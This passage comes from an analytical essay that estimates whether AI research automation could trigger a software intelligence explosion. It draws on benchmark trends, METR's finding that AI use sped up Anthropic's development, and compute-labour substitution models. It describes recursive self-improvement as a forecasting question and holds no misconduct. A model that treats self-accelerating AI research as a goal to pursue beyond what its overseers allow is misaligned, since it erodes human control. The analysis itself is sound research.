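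Epoch AI tested the separate-lines account more formally in April 2026. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data available up to a given date and checked how well each predicted later results. For the index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, though several accelerating curves did almost as well. In the separate-lines fit, reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Ho and colleagues, whose work the index builds on, had warned that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break.

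Whether the line jumped or became steeper matters for r. After a single gain, the line jumps and then returns to its old slope. In the data to June 2026, the line jumped about 4.7 points in September 2024, equal to nine months of progress at the old pace. By September 2026, the steeper slope had added about 15 more points, so most of the lead over the old trend came from two years of faster progress.

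That pace does not appear to be falling. The best score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150 in August 2025, or 14.8 points a year, and then to 162.5 in June 2026, or 14.9 points a year. Epoch AI's line, fitted to models up to June and extrapolated to 3 September 2026, gives a score of 165.3 (90 percent interval 162.0 to 170.8). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at about that time, and Epoch AI gives it a score of 166.

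If the extra growth had faded as in the worked example, it would have averaged about 40 percent as much in the second year as in the first. The index would then have gained about 10 points a year after GPT-5 and reached about 160 by September 2026. The 6-point gap is about twice the uncertainty in a single model's score, so the simplest version of the burst, with one rise in θ and steady growth in everything else, fits poorly.

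Scores on one other benchmark, WeirdML, showed no burst, and a single straight line predicted them best. WeirdML asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual problems, with five attempts and no outside tools. Companies have probably not trained their models for such restricted conditions, so the result would fit the view that reasoning training helps most on the kinds of task it covers. But WeirdML had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

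### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons show a similar pattern up to early 2026 and provide little information after that. Epoch AI finds that growth in the series sped up by 40 percent starting in October 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post, estimates that time horizons grow about tenfold a year, up from about threefold a year before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. Epoch AI's projection relies on the same mechanism.

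The LessWrong forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* disputes the link between the faster trend and reasoning models. It dates the start of the faster trend to February or March 2024 and notes that several models without built-in reasoning lie on it. Fitting two connected lines could again have moved the date forward, but that would not explain why those models lie on the faster trend. If the speed-up began before reasoning training, part of it has another cause, and growth would not fall all the way back to the old rate when reasoning gains fade.

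The series can't be used to test the prediction of a slowdown. Models have outgrown METR's tasks, so faster growth and a slowdown would now look much the same on its chart. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but few tasks are long enough to pin down the limits of the newest models. In late 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an upper limit above 20 hours that it considered likely to be noise, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. By April 2026 the longest horizon was about 17 hours, according to Globaia, and METR flags anything above 16 hours as less reliable.

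### What the two series mix together

Neither series isolates software progress, because the index and the time horizons also rise when companies train with more compute, let models think for longer or spend more on reinforcement learning. As in the earlier example, growth in reinforcement learning compute can look like better methods. Companies also aim much of their training at programming and mathematics, which make up a large part of both measures, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems.

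The software progress implied by the index depends heavily on how fast training compute grew. At Cunningham and colleagues' rate of 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, 14 points a year correspond to 8.6 times as much effective compute. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, software improved only 1.9-fold and r is about 0.6. If training compute did not grow, all of the gain came from software and r is about 1.9. The same conversion gives 2.5-fold growth in effective compute for the non-reasoning years, which is less than the growth in training compute alone and would mean that software got worse. The conversion therefore can't hold for both periods, and a steady trend on the index isn't enough to estimate r.

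The size of a point can also change, because Epoch AI refits the scale as new results arrive. GPT-5.2's score, for example, moved from 152.0 to 153.3 between two editions. A steady gain of 14 points a year on this scale does not imply that software efficiency grows at a constant rate.

### A steady line can hide a fading burst

AI systems' own contribution to research also complicates the test. It grew during the same months in which the effects of reasoning training should have faded, so it could have hidden the fading. In the worked example, software is improving 4.5-fold a year one year after the new method arrives. Without help from AI, progress slows to 3.6-fold over the next year. If AI doubles each researcher's output during that year, total effort grows at a rate of 1.38 instead of 1.15, and progress slows only to 4.0-fold. If effort grows at 1.53, the rate implied by Anthropic's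 code output, progress stays at about 4.4-fold and the burst hardly appears to fade.

In that last case, dividing growth by only the human and compute inputs gives an r of 1.3. Including AI labour gives 0.97, almost exactly the true value.

METR investigated this at one company, studying Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and publishing its findings on 5 November. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty.

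Taken at face value, those figures imply that progress, excluding AI's contribution, was about 1.2 times as fast as before. The comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, already includes the first reasoning models, so the pace had not slowed after their release. But METR warned that growth in 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would exaggerate any later speed-up. It also noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

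The choice of models and dates also has a large effect here. On Epoch AI's public index, Anthropic's best released models gained about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they gained about 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. Extending the second period to Claude Fable 5.1 in September lowers its rate to between 18 and 19 points a year, 1.4 times the rate before Sonnet 4.5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a one-time jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

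Outsiders can't check that claim, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A proper test of whether the gains are fading would need the software gain from one company's models in each year since 2023, along with the company's compute at every training stage and its AI labour. METR has seen some of those data, but they aren't public.

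## Adjusting for research on fixed compute

The r values calculated from OpenAI's inputs come from a period when its research compute grew 3.7-fold a year and its staff grew 2.3-fold. In a software intelligence explosion, compute stays fixed and only AI labour grows. Compute then adds nothing to the growth of research effort, so an analyst has to reduce r before comparing it with the threshold of 1.

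### Labour-only r

The size of the reduction depends on how well labour can make up for missing compute. Economists often start with the Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies powers of the two inputs:

E = K^εK · L^(1−εK)

E is research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is labour, and the compute elasticity εK is a constant. If εK is two thirds, a company with fixed compute needs 8 times as much labour to double its research effort.

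Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, that K is fixed and that labour grows in proportion to software efficiency, A. Effort is then proportional to A^(1−εK), and the law of motion becomes:

(growth rate of A) ∝ A^((1−εK)·λ − β)

Progress accelerates when the labour-only r, (1−εK) · λ/β, is above 1. If r is 2.0 and εK is two thirds, the labour-only r is 0.67, so a doubling of labour eventually yields two thirds of a doubling of software. The better software then supplies less than a second doubling of labour, and the feedback loop fades.

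The pace of software progress can fade slowly. Forethought uses the same function and derives that each doubling of software takes 2^(β − (1−εK)·λ) times as long as the one before. With λ at 0.6, an r of 2.0 and an εK of two thirds, each doubling takes 7 percent longer than the last, so the pace halves only after ten doublings, when software is about 1,000 times as efficient. With Forethought's own median values, each doubling instead takes about 3 percent less time than the last.

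Ho and Whitfill took their εK of two thirds from compute's share of OpenAI's research spending. The share equals the elasticity if a company spends its budget well, because it then can't gain by moving a dollar between compute and salaries. An extra dollar of compute raises effort by a proportion equal to εK divided by compute spending, and an extra dollar of salary raises it by (1−εK) divided by salary spending. These are equal only if εK is compute's share of the budget.

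The method has two weaknesses. If OpenAI couldn't buy as many chips as it wanted, an extra dollar of compute was worth more than an extra dollar of salary, and the true εK is higher than the share. The share also comes from a company with a few thousand employees, so using it for millions of AI researchers on the same chips assumes that the Cobb-Douglas form still holds at that scale.

### The recalculated values

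The table applies the reduction to the OpenAI-based estimates. The last two columns each change one assumption.

| Software progress per year | r, both inputs growing | Labour-only r, εK = 2/3 | Labour-only r, εK = 1/2 | εK = 2/3, with research labour doubling twice per doubling of training efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 5 times | 1.4 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
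| 10 times | 2.0 | 0.67 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 16 times | 2.4 | 0.80 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 60 times | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

With εK at two thirds, software has to improve about 32 times a year for labour-only r to reach 1. The only estimate above that is Scher's weighted average of 60 times, which is inflated by catch-up progress. If Ho's best guess of 10 times a year is right, including post-training doubles the estimate of r without making the loop explosive. But the threshold rate is very sensitive to εK. Across Ho and Whitfill's range for compute's share of spending, it rises from about 15 times a year at 59 percent to about 115 at 75 percent.

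The last column uses Forethought's conversion factor of 2 between training efficiency and research labour. This factor lowers the threshold rate from 32 to about 5.6 times a year, which is within the range of the better benchmark estimates. The full factor is probably too high for reasoning training, because longer answers mean fewer copies can run on the same compute. At a rate of 5 times a year, a conversion factor between 1 and 2 gives a labour-only r between 0.47 and 0.93.

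The conversion factor also explains why Forethought's final estimates of r are higher, at 1.7 for roughly the present and 1.2 for 2030. Forethought cuts r by only a quarter to account for the missing growth in experiments, then multiplies it by 9/16 for the fixed scale of hardware. The two adjustments keep 42 percent of r, not much more than the third that remains in Ho and Whitfill's method. Without the doubling for research labour, Forethought's estimates would be 0.85 and 0.6.

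The cut of a quarter is hard to reconcile with Forethought's model, which gives labour and compute equal weight. If compute and the number of researchers had grown equally fast, compute would have supplied half the growth in effort, and removing it would halve r. Forethought's argument that the number of experiments at the scale of the best models has hardly grown supports a cut smaller than half. If that number had not grown at all, growing compute would have contributed nothing to past progress and r would need no cut, so a quarter is midway between the two cases.

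### Whether labour can replace experiments

Whitfill and Wu tested the Cobb-Douglas assumption with a more general function, in which a parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ equals 1. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute caps effort however much labour a company adds.

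| σ | Condition for an explosion on fixed compute | Consequence if r is 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ/β above 1 | Progress accelerates, because r needs no reduction in the long run |
| Exactly 1 | (1−εK) · λ/β above 1 | Progress fades, because labour-only r is 0.67 |
| Below 1 | β below 0 | Progress fades for any positive β |

A β below 0 would mean that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers alone could then cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

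They estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. If a company minimises its costs, its ratio of compute to staff rises by σ percent when wages rise by one percent relative to the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies increased their compute per employee so much that compute's share of spending rose. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

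Whitfill and Wu's second version counts near-frontier experiments instead of compute. The price of these experiments rose faster than wages, yet the companies devoted a growing share of spending to them, as they would if labour could not replace experiments. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour without extra experiments achieves nothing.

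The data cover only 27 combinations of company and year, too few to settle which version is right. The second version assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute, which fixes the number of large experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The second version's result also fits poorly with steady software progress. If the number of experiments limited effort and did not grow, effort did not grow either, and constant progress from constant effort implies that ideas did not get harder to find. Either labour was the scarce input for much of the period, or the number of useful experiments grew in a way the data don't capture.

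The first version is also less robust than it looks. A different way of calculating compute prices lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, although Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as giving qualitatively similar results. Restricting the data to 2020 and later gives 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67.

A σ slightly below 1 and a σ near 0 both rule out an explosion in the long run, but they differ greatly in practice. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a function with a σ of 0.83. If labour and compute start with equal weights, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. A starting weight of two thirds for compute lowers the speed-up to about 8-fold. With that two-thirds weight, the maximum speed-up is about 30-fold at a σ of 0.89 and only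 about 5 percent at a σ of 0.1. Compute could therefore limit progress in the long run and still allow years of progress within a single year.

Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute that experiments need. If every doubling of software halves the compute per experiment, the supply of experiments doubles along with the supply of AI researchers. Effort then grows in proportion to A for any value of σ, and the condition for acceleration is again r > 1. Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't apply to experiments near the frontier. The company's largest models benefit from the same algorithms, so a fair test of a new idea still takes the same fraction of the chips.

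Forethought's small reduction and Whitfill and Wu's second result both depend on the idea that only large experiments matter. But when only large experiments are counted in the data, labour and experiments are strong complements, in which case fixed compute would stop an explosion. An analyst who uses this idea to justify a small reduction should also explain why extra labour could replace large experiments.

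### What a post-training experiment costs

Forethought's other reason for a small cut is that experiments are much less of a bottleneck in post-training. Some post-training work clearly needs little compute, since a researcher can test a new prompt or scaffold without training anything. But reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress, needs more.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for the systematic study of reinforcement learning in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. They first tested individual design choices in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, because some choices made training unstable beyond that. They then combined the best choices into one recipe and left out one choice at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. The longest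 run took 100,000 GPU-hours.

These amounts are small next to pretraining. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a model related to R1. That was 3.75 percent of the compute used for pretraining, though Epoch AI's estimate for R1 itself was about 20 percent of the pretraining cost. The 3.75 percent figure implies that pretraining took about 2.7 million GPU-hours, enough for roughly 170 of the 16,000-hour experiments, or fewer after allowing for the faster chips in Khatri and colleagues' study. So Forethought was right about the absolute amount of compute in early 2025.

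A full-scale experiment takes more compute as the final run grows, and at xAI reinforcement learning apparently grew to match pretraining. The important question now is how far researchers can shrink an experiment and still trust the result. Khatri and colleagues found that methods that lead at small budgets can lose at large ones. Small batches of training problems, for example, looked better early in a run but fell behind later. Stable recipes were more predictable. A curve fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours predicted performance at 16,000, and one fitted to the first 50,000 predicted the result at 100,000. On a larger model, a fit to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted performance at 45,000.

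Predictions of this kind cut the compute for an experiment by a factor of two or three, which helps but leaves much of the bottleneck in place. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar limit in mathematics, where predictions were highly reliable up to twice the compute. Predictions varied more for coding and planning because training was noisier, and those tasks are closer to AI research than mathematics is.

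Researchers can also save compute by experimenting on a smaller model, and Khatri and colleagues' recipe worked on a much larger one without changes. But tests on a small model can miss useful changes. Using higher numerical precision in the last layer made little difference to the final recipe on the 8-billion-parameter model but improved training on the larger one, so a researcher who had tested only the small model might have dropped it.

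Nobody has published spending shares for post-training alone, so its εK is unknown. With a value of one half, the table gives a labour-only r of 1.1 at 10 times a year and 0.75 at 5 times. The evidence on costs supports a value somewhat below two thirds for the early reasoning models, but gives little reason to expect it to stay below that as reinforcement learning runs grow.

### Gains that grow with training compute

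Fixed compute also limits the size of the largest training run. That matters if some measured software progress came from running existing methods at larger scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests. In its experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 with no change to the algorithm.

In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho extends the trend to 10^23 operations and gets a gain of more than 20,000-fold. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17, so this is an extrapolation over about six factors of ten, and small errors in the slope change the result a lot. A power law through the two measurements gives about 14,000-fold at 10^23. An exponent 25% smaller gives about 2,900-fold, and one 25% larger gives about 65,000-fold.

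The power law also gives a rough estimate of how much this affects r. Each tenfold increase in training compute raises the transformer's advantage about 2.6-fold. Compute for the largest training runs grew about 4.5-fold a year, which adds a factor of 1.9 a year to apparent software progress without any new ideas. Removing this factor from the pretraining rate of 2.8 times a year leaves 1.5 times a year, and lowers labour-only r from about 0.3 to 0.12.

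That correction should not carry over unchanged to the recent rates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* shows that the measured rate depends on the older algorithm chosen for comparison. Its example is a series of ever larger transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows 63 percent a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about 2-fold. Benchmark studies of 2023 to 2025 mostly compare transformers with other transformers, so they contain much less of this effect than the 2012 to 2023 series does.

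New methods that work best at large scale would also keep their value if compute were fixed. If AI researchers found another architecture as good as the transformer, they could immediately use it on all their chips and get the full gain for that scale. They would miss only the further gains from adding chips. Such a method might be harder to find, though, because its advantage may not show up in small experiments. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, on the opposite problem, that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

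Ho cites Khatri and colleagues' study as evidence that gains from reinforcement learning depend on scale too. They modelled a model's pass rate R after training with compute C as:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

In this formula, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling the recipe approaches, not software efficiency. C_mid is the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the paper's tests of single design choices, the precision fix raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

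Suppose two recipes have these ceilings and start from a pass rate of 0.25, with C_mid and B both equal to 1 (invented values). With 1 unit of compute, the better recipe reaches 0.43, and the weaker one needs 2 units to match it. With 2 units, the better recipe reaches 0.49, and the weaker one needs 8. From 3 units on, the weaker recipe can't match the better one with any amount of compute. The same fix is therefore a twofold, fourfold or unlimited gain, depending on the training budget. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* adds that this levelling-off typically appears only late in training, far beyond the compute budgets most researchers have.

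On fixed compute, a company would still benefit from a better recipe at its current budget. But Khatri and colleagues also raised the ceiling by using larger models, larger batches and longer answers, which all take more compute. An analyst who counts those gains as software progress will overestimate how fast software can keep improving on the same chips.

Ho argues that scale effects make existing estimates of r too high, but he thinks this may apply less to better data. Capabilities improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and he finds this easier to explain by better data than by methods that improve with scale. If he is right, AI systems might be able to cause an explosion by building better reinforcement learning environments, though he doesn't know how far that could go.

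Gains from better data could also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a large comparison of pretraining datasets in which the newest was about 10 times as efficient as older ones, while most of the older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another. The comparison used training runs of 10^20 to 10^22 operations, at least 10,000 times smaller than the largest runs of 2025. It is unknown whether the advantage of better data grows or shrinks between those sizes.
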